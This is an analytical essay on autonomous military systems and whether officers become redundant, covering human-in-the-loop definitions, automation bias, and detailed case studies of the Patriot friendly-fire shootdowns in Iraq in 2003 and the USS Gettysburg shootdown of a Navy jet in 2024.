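# Over-reliance on autonomous military systems: whether officers become redundant, and the limits of full autonomy in combat

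## What it means for an officer to be redundant

An officer is a member of an armed force who has authority to command others. In combat, officers decide what their force attacks and under what limits, and they answer to their superiors, and sometimes to a court, for what happens. Armed forces have been handing parts of this work to machines since the 1970s, when engineers developed naval guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Newer software recommends targets, assigns drones to them and changes the assignments during an attack. Some military writers now argue that an officer who has to approve each step mostly slows the force down.

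An officer would be redundant if the force fought just as well without one, did no more harm to its own troops or civilians, and still had someone accountable for the result. Most arguments cover only part of this test, because an officer has several jobs in an attack and machines are much better at some of them than at others.

### What officers do in an attack

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine on choosing and attacking targets, divides the work into six phases. A commander first states the objective and issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as identifying one, what the force may do to it, and who else may approve it. The staff then look for targets whose loss would serve the objective, and compare the weapons that could do this. The commander decides and assigns forces. Units plan and carry out the attack, and afterwards the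 staff assess whether it worked. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. The human-factors researcher Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that deciding what to hit may take hundreds of people several months, although the drone pilot at the end of the chain gets most of the public attention. The staff have much less time when targets turn up unexpectedly.

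An officer's job can be summarized as six functions. The table uses an imagined strike on an enemy radar to show what would happen to each under self-tasking, meaning a system's ability to divide, assign, sequence and revise its own tasks to reach a goal that people have set.

| Officer's task | In the radar strike | Under self-tasking |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and limits | "Silence the radar by dawn, and leave the clinic next door alone" | Stays with people |
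| Judge the situation | Work out whether the radar is real or a decoy | Moves largely to the machine |
| Approve the target | Say yes or no to this attack | Stays with people unless the weapon is autonomous |
| Supervise | Watch the attack and send more drones if the first ones fail | The machine re-assigns the drones; a person may still watch |
| Stop | Call it off when a bus pulls up | Stays with people while time and radio links allow |
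| Answer for the result | Explain why the strike hit the clinic | Stays with people |

James Lacey (2026), in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order*, describes how far the middle rows could go. Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, imagines a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets. If it loses 1,000 drones on the first target, software agents re-assign some of the other 9,000 without an officer writing the order. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher-level agent diverts drones from elsewhere, again without an officer writing the order.

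Armies already allow something like self-tasking among people. Under what the US Joint Chiefs of Staff call mission command, a commander's orders concentrate on the purpose of an operation, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. AI agents differ from human subordinates when something goes wrong. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the US military to treat AI agents as subordinates, but concedes that while tasks pass down a chain of agents, answerability does not. A commander can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails. An agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind, so only the commander who fielded it is answerable, even for tasks that no human wrote. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) separates what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does, which is to make decisions and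 lead. In those terms, self-tasking agents take over some of the commander's decisions, but the commander remains accountable for the results.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers classify these weapons by a person's role in "the loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Just Security gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before it goes on, as when a fighter pilot identifies an aircraft as hostile and launches a missile at it. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Once a warship's crew switches on a Phalanx or Goalkeeper gun, for example, it fires at anything that approaches within the speed and angle limits the crew has set. Schraagen notes that these guns will also destroy a friendly target within those limits. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene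 after launch. The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies a search pattern over an area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy is one, and so is the Phalanx, because its crew can interrupt it but doesn't have to approve each shot. A decision-support system recommends targets or plans, which a person then accepts or rejects. Israel's Lavender, for example, flags individuals as suspected militants, and a pilot may then carry out the strike with an ordinary bomb.

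On paper, Lavender leaves the officer more to do than a Harpy does, but in practice the officer's role may be very small. Lacey repeats reports that early in the Gaza war, Lavender produced targets so fast that commanders had 20 seconds to decide on each. Approval is only nominal when the officer lacks the time, information or skill to refuse. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

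Another weakness of the loop labels is that they depend on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the pilot's missile. The pilot chooses the target, but the missile then flies to a set area, switches on its own radar, picks up a target there and steers into it. A human is in the loop if it starts with the pilot's decision, but not if it starts when the missile's radar comes on. A legal scholar quoted by DiNapoli (2026) in *The End of the Loop* adds that some equipment can run in any of the three modes, depending on what its operator prefers.

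People still have a part in an attack by a weapon that is "out of the loop". The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* proposes "human-starts-the-loop" as a better name, because people set the weapon's parameters and switch it on. The philosopher Wood (2026) argues that soldiers who limit where a weapon may go and what it may hit remain in control of it, and responsible for it, even when they can't call it back. Wood compares them to someone who sets a thermostat and controls the room's temperature all day without touching it again. But Wood also holds that a person who merely presses the release button may have no real control, because they don't understand the machine or the situation.

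That seems right about responsibility, but it is less reassuring about outcomes. In Wood's own example, a thermostat cannot detect that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the office is cold, and Wood attributes the failure to the person who forgot to plan for the visit. In a war, though, planners often could not have foreseen an event such as a bus pulling up beside the radar after launch, and a person who was still watching could have dealt with it.

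### Too slow, no more accurate, or not needed

Calling an officer redundant can mean that the officer is too slow to help, that the officer does not improve accuracy, or that nobody needs the officer at all. People often treat these three claims as one.

Whether an officer is too slow depends on how long a decision takes and how long the enemy allows for it, not on how good the decision is. An officer who takes four minutes to review a strike and notices that the target is a friendly vehicle is well worth having if the force has four minutes, but is no use for that task if it has ten seconds.

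Showing that an officer adds no accuracy requires a count of mistakes made with and without the officer. The count has to include the mistakes officers introduce as well as the ones they catch. Few people who argue about this in general terms have such a count.

The claim that nobody needs the officer is much stronger, and it doesn't follow from the other two. A force could stop asking officers to approve each shot and still depend on them to choose the objective, set the limits and answer for the outcome. Even Lacey, who thinks that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose, doesn't claim that officers are unnecessary. He would have people decide whether to start a war and write the "commander's intent", a statement of aims and limits that might run to tens of thousands of pages. Staff officers would have to finish it before the fighting began, and they would need to know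 more about war than any staff before them. His prediction also depends on the arrival of AI that matches humans at every cognitive task, and he accepts that such systems may collapse when they meet something outside their training data.

### The case for taking the human out

The argument that officers are redundant is strongest where time is shortest. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so a ship that first detects one 15 kilometres away has some 45 seconds to identify it, aim and destroy it, and several missiles may arrive together. This is why navies accepted automatic guns decades ago. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, faces the same pressure on a larger scale. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers want AI to speed up decisions there.

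Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, accept that human judgment takes time but think the delay is worthwhile, since only a person can weigh whether the harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. Their argument works for a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, but not for an incoming missile, which leaves no time for that judgment.

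Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in September 2026 that American formations must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). Jamming makes a drone useless if it needs a person's approval over a radio link, unless it can carry on alone when the link is cut. Ukrainian start-ups have built drones that can do so, according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*. Jamming also undermines the compromise of keeping a human on the loop, because a supervisor with no signal can't intervene.

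An army that means to launch drones by the thousand also cannot find a pilot for each one. Ukraine makes eight million drones a year, by Lacey's figure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time, and China has announced a figure of 200. "Control" must be limited at that ratio, since a person who divided a minute equally among 110 drones would give each about half a second.

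Software could also shrink headquarters. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, proposes trial units of ten people (a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifier, a lawyer and five non-commissioned officers), with software agents doing everything else. He argues for reducing the number of officers, not eliminating them. The evidence is slight so far, because Nichols draws mainly on a set of agents he runs as a hobby in his basement, and he would exclude lethal force from the trials for now.

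The last argument is that people make terrible mistakes. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, admits that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the error. He still wants a person to make the decision in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle, and he would consider autonomous weapons only in less cluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude. But the sky can be cluttered too, as when the American Patriot air defence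 system shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which matters as much for the argument as the error does.

His story supports giving an officer a machine that checks the evidence, but it doesn't show that the machine would do better alone. Judging that requires knowing how people and machines perform together.

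### Why supervisors stop checking

A person who works with a machine may not judge independently of it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, which they call an error of omission. An officer who approves a strike on a friendly vehicle because the software labelled it hostile makes the first error, and one who overlooks an approaching aircraft because no alarm sounded makes the second.

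Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment that tested for both. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments only. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and warned those with the aid that it was very good but could be wrong. Students made an error of commission when they followed a false prompt from the computer even though the gauges contradicted it. They could have caught the mistake by checking the gauges, but an officer with a single screen often has no such check.

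The opposite of over-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. It matters just as much here, because an officer who overrules good advice makes the force less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies in West Point cadets and the general public.

Better machines make fewer errors, but they also make people worse at catching the ones that remain, so they don't cure automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't fix it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which deals with medicine, says people begin to question a system less once they perceive it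 as about 70 percent reliable, which is a low threshold for a weapon.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that apparent complacency often results from decisions made under uncertainty. If an alarm has caught nearly everything so far, its silence is decent evidence that nothing is wrong, and a busy person will sensibly turn to other tasks.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a wary officer catches 80 of the errors. Twenty get through. The force then buys a machine that makes only ten errors in 1,000 recommendations. The officer, who now rarely sees an error, catches two, and eight get through. The force is safer than before, but anyone who measured the officer's contribution at this point would conclude that the job could go, even though an officer as alert as before would have caught eight of the ten errors.

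The decline may also be hard to reverse. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop a feel for battle through practice and need experience to keep it, and that deferring to software takes that practice away. If so, officers whose main job is to approve a machine's recommendations will, after some years, be able to do little else well.

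## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: an automated air defence shoots down allied aircraft

The US Army's Patriot batteries can shoot down aircraft and missiles with little help from their crews. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Several inquiries followed, and together they show in some detail how errors by the crews and the system combined.

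### How a battery fires

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin, the engagement control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. Above it are a battalion command post, which coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority that can give or refuse permission to fire. An engagement runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar picks up an object and the computer begins to follow it. Operators call the resulting record of its movement a track.
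2. The battery sends out a coded radio query. This is IFF, identification friend or foe, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer it automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.
3. The computer compares the track with stored criteria such as flight profile, counts a missing IFF reply against it, and puts a symbol on the screen. The symbol may stand for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself.
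4. The crew add what the computer lacks, such as reports from headquarters and the rules of engagement. They can also call up more data on the track.
5. The battery fires, and the missile steers to the target. The crew can still abort it in flight.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the crew's role in firing depends on which mode is selected. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop and makes Patriot an autonomous weapon.

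Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and was an early sceptic about the automatic mode. Its logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is much more crowded. Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, studies that Hawley took part in found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

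That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. The Army was very pleased with the results, although critics disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, recounts how a timing error in the software let a Scud through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 soldiers. Specialists had already written a fix, but nobody had treated it as urgent.

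### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry and describes the information available to the battery's crew.

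The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried it by identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no answer. They then fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were poorly suited to this war. They were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending towards its base happened to fit them. The RAF board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

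IFF should have prevented the mistake. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches on the way home. The battery couldn't use Mode 1 instead because it had not loaded the codes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew talked to battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the wider network, not that the machine acted by itself. The board believed that, with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

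Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, on an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but measures from the computer's classification of the aircraft to its destruction. The one-minute figure seems the most reliable, since the RAF board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the ten seconds in passing.

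The difference matters because the board also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with a minute to decide could have used some of that time to wait. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

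US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline. The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. It also cleared the navigator of switching the transponder off; soldiers in another Patriot battery had at first heard that the dead airmen were to blame.

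### The F-16 and the F/A-18

By then pilots were afraid of the Patriots. A day after the loss of the Tornado, a battery south of Najaf locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the other battery had mistaken the Tornado for, and damaged the radar. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported no casualties. This was also friendly fire, but a human pilot chose to shoot. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one and had done the right thing.

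Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, also said in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

A different fault led to White's death. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their signals could produce a false ballistic missile track. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Texas television station, describes seeing such tracks while embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre yelling at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters they had just nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but the Army had not told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

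After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. This nominally put a human back in the loop, but with the system still in automatic mode, readying a launcher also meant firing it.

Just after midnight on 2 April, White was near Karbala, on the way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. One battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion command post designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made everyone "increasingly confident". But if the radars were producing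 the false track between them, their agreement was weak evidence of a missile, because the crews were counting one error as several independent sightings.

The tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources say that two missiles had launched before anyone could open the display that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. According to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found none, and picked up White's jet.

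Accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that an operator approved the machine's recommendation without checking it independently. If an operator did approve a false missile track, this was ordinary automation bias. In Hawley's more specific account, the crew lost track of which mode the machine was in, and it fired before anyone meant it to. Riggs's sources describe much the same sequence, but the evidence is incomplete because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

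In two other cases, officers held their fire. White's flight leader was in a second F/A-18, which also appeared as a missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. According to Riggs's sources, that battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited and looked more closely at the flight data. They had more time because they were farther to the rear. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once and could not reach the command post. It had authority to fire, but its officers now distrusted the system and did not. These accounts rest on unnamed Army sources, but they are the best evidence from the war that officers can add something to an automatic air defence.

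Central Command announced in December 2004, more than 20 months after the shootdown that killed White, that no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either. He was much angrier that nobody had warned the other services about the false tracks.

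### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the war, or two aircraft in eleven engagements by US units. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi missiles. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, or three in twelve, because it includes the F-16 incident. The Patriot never fired in that incident, so the lower figure better measures how often it shot at the wrong target.

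The number of missiles launched is uncertain. Central Command had not announced a total when Arms Control Today asked about the war in April 2003 for its article *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, gives 22, which would fit eleven engagements with two missiles each, though the match may be a coincidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists a briefing on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", so there may have been more volleys than engagements.

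Patriot could have told jets from missiles correctly nearly all the time and still produced the 18 percent figure, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, against nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and rounds the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. UPI's contemporary figure of more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq each day is consistent with the board's count.

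Suppose that a Patriot shoots at every real missile, and also shoots by mistake at some small fraction *e* of friendly flights. The share of its targets that are friendly is then

41,000 × *e* ÷ (41,000 × *e* + 9).

The table shows the result for several error rates. The third row matches what happened.

| Friendly flights shot at by mistake | Expected friendly targets | Real missiles engaged | Friendly share of all targets |
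|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

Even a system that correctly left alone 99.995 percent of friendly flights would therefore have produced the Army's 18 percent. To bring the friendly share of engagements below one percent, it would have needed to make fewer than one mistake in about 450,000 flights. In a war with 900 enemy missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 percent of engagements, and few people would have called the automatic mode a failure. The Defense Science Board similarly said that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which the Iraq war did not involve.

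This calculation somewhat understates the error rate for flights that came near a Patriot, because many of the 41,000 never did. On the other hand, a single flight could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries in the region. If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and the board itself refers to millions. The risk also varied between flights. A jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery was in far more danger than average.

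A missile symbol on a crew's screen was weaker evidence of a real missile than the table suggests. Central Command counted about fifteen Iraqi missiles, including six that the Patriots did not engage because of where they were going to land. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, only about 7 percent of the missile tracks were real. Almost none of the false tracks led to a Patriot launch. Software may have discarded some because they threatened nothing, but in several of the cases Riggs describes, people held their fire.

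### Why the crews trusted the machine

In a 2004 e-mail about the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He had complained that crews lacked vigilance, failed to take in what was on their screens, and trusted automation absolutely. His question eventually reached Hawley, whose team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

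They concluded that the crews were not mainly to blame. The Army had automated whatever it could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training did not cover this. Instead, the Army's inquiry found a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews mistook their skill at these for readiness, although operators were needed in the situations that did not follow a routine. The Army had also cut training and crew experience after 1991, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

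Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automated. A soldier at the console may be able to stop a launch but doesn't know when to. In Hawley's experience, the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. More time alone would not have made such a crew's approval more than a formality.

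Better training would help, but Hawley doubts that it would be enough. Monitoring is hard mental work, and people cannot stay fully alert for hours while nothing happens. When something does happen, they take longer to work out what is going on than operators who have been controlling the system all along. Their skills also fade with disuse, as airline pilots' do when they rely too much on the autopilot. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which a person has to step in are also the hardest to simulate.

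*Machine Failing* places the blame even earlier, on how the Army buys software. Soldiers tried the system only at the end of development, when changing the design was too expensive. Hawley recalls one early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and the Army fielded it anyway. According to the article, more experienced crews probably would not have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to go on.

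That is too pessimistic for the two fatal cases. The RAF board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and officers spared the second F/A-18 by looking at data the system already had. But the article is right that training soldiers to catch a known fault is a poor substitute for fixing it. Taking the machine away does not remove the problem either, since officers aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two returning Navy jets in 2024, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

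Hawley would keep the automatic mode. A crew that insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and in that situation trusting the system too little would be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force first responded to White's death by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own approval for every engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave no time for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. The rule stopped the friendly fire, but Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles, so its effect on missile defence was never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements in 2017.

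The Army then replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, and readying a launcher no longer sets off a missile. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes the control as a step back from full automation. Instructors began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications and having them practise on incidents like those of 2003. The British board recommended 12 changes. The head of RAF Strike Command added a check with a ground or air controller after every take-off that the IFF was working, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

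The training reforms were limited. In 2005 and 2006 a unit prepared to test new Patriot software, which the Army had written partly to fix the faults seen in Iraq, and a larger command post designed to give commanders a better picture of the airspace. Hawley's team watched the unit complete its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". Around 2010 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that operating Patriot took more expertise than Army training provided. By then, Hawley's team had shown in a trial with an operational unit that training built around hard cases worked. The Army bought more of the training equipment but largely kept its existing teaching methods, and it kept moving soldiers to new posts before they had mastered the job. In 2017 Hawley reported that the same kinds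 of mistake still occurred whenever a test departed from its script.

The rules on automatic fire have lasted better, but they depend on the computer classifying the target correctly. Brookings reports that a later Army manual lets crews engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. In 2003 the computer labelled the F/A-18 a ballistic missile and the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, so the rule would have protected neither aircraft unless the crew had also switched on Weapon Safe or had to wait for the Air Force's permission.

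It is unclear whether Patriot has shot down allied aircraft in combat again. On 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, and all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous officials quoted in the Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, which would make the incident a pilot's error.

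## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a human decision shoots down a friendly aircraft

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. Gettysburg's air defence system, Aegis, can fire without human approval, as Patriot can, but the captain made the decision to shoot. The incident supports removing the officer from such decisions only if a machine would have done better with the same information.

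### About a minute from detection to launch

Gettysburg was part of the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea on 14 December to protect shipping from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser arrived four days later and took charge of the group's air defence. On the evening of 21 December the carrier's jets attacked Houthi positions for the first time, and the Houthis retaliated with drones and cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

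Air Force Times and *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) both reconstruct the night from the Navy's investigation report. The times below are in GMT, three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.15 p.m. | Gettysburg loses Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. The outage lasts almost three hours. |
| 6.17 p.m. | The strike aircraft take off. |
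| 8.03 p.m. | They report dropping their weapons. A radar plane picks up eight more threats, and commanders switch some of the jets to defending the ships. |
| 9.51 p.m. | The last strike aircraft lands. Some defending fighters, jets serving as tankers and the radar plane are still in the air. |
| 11.23 p.m. | Gettysburg detects two objects approaching. |
| 11.24 p.m. | The ship announces by radio that it is engaging one of them, and fires. |
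| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the other. |
| 11.25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on what had been a "missile". A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us." |
| Next five minutes, nearly | The strike group's watch officer gives no order to cease fire. |

Air Force Times puts the two launches a minute later than Shukla does, but the interval between them is similar.

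The first jet was a tanker coming in to land, flying at 300 knots and passing 2,000 feet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the tanker's crew watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone, until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet, about five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then another missile launch, and lit the afterburners. The pilot had a hand on the ejection handle when the second missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. The ship's own helicopter was close by throughout, but nobody had warned its crew of either shot, and the flash of the first launch had overwhelmed their night-vision goggles.

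### What had broken

According to Shukla, Gettysburg had deployed with known problems in three systems that help a crew recognise friendly aircraft: IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which merges the radar data of several ships and aircraft into one picture. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF, when the expected number was zero. Mode 5 failed five more times in the five hours before the shootdown, and each time the crew reset it without telling the strike group, whose standing orders required every ship to have a working IFF.

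The radar picture was also incomplete. A cruiser has to shut down part of its main radar while landing a helicopter to avoid harming the aircraft, and Gettysburg restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The E-2D radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that Aegis should still have stopped the shot. He explains that the system sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and blocks the launch if the aircraft answers correctly. But three kinds of message tended to get stuck in its command software: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. The Navy had delivered the software with these faults without telling the ship's crew. If Eyer is right, the safety lock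 failed because the Mode 5 reply never reached it.

Eyer wrote in February 2025, ten months before the Navy published its report, and relied on unnamed sources. The Navy later confirmed much of his account. An official told reporters that the fault between IFF and Aegis was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement or with the article's own description of an IFF malfunction that night.

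### Why nobody stopped the shot

While the jets were flying back, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The new team did not know that the IFF had failed and believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown". It is unclear whether a sailor or one of Aegis's automatic rules assigned that label, but it was people who concluded that the aircraft were missiles.

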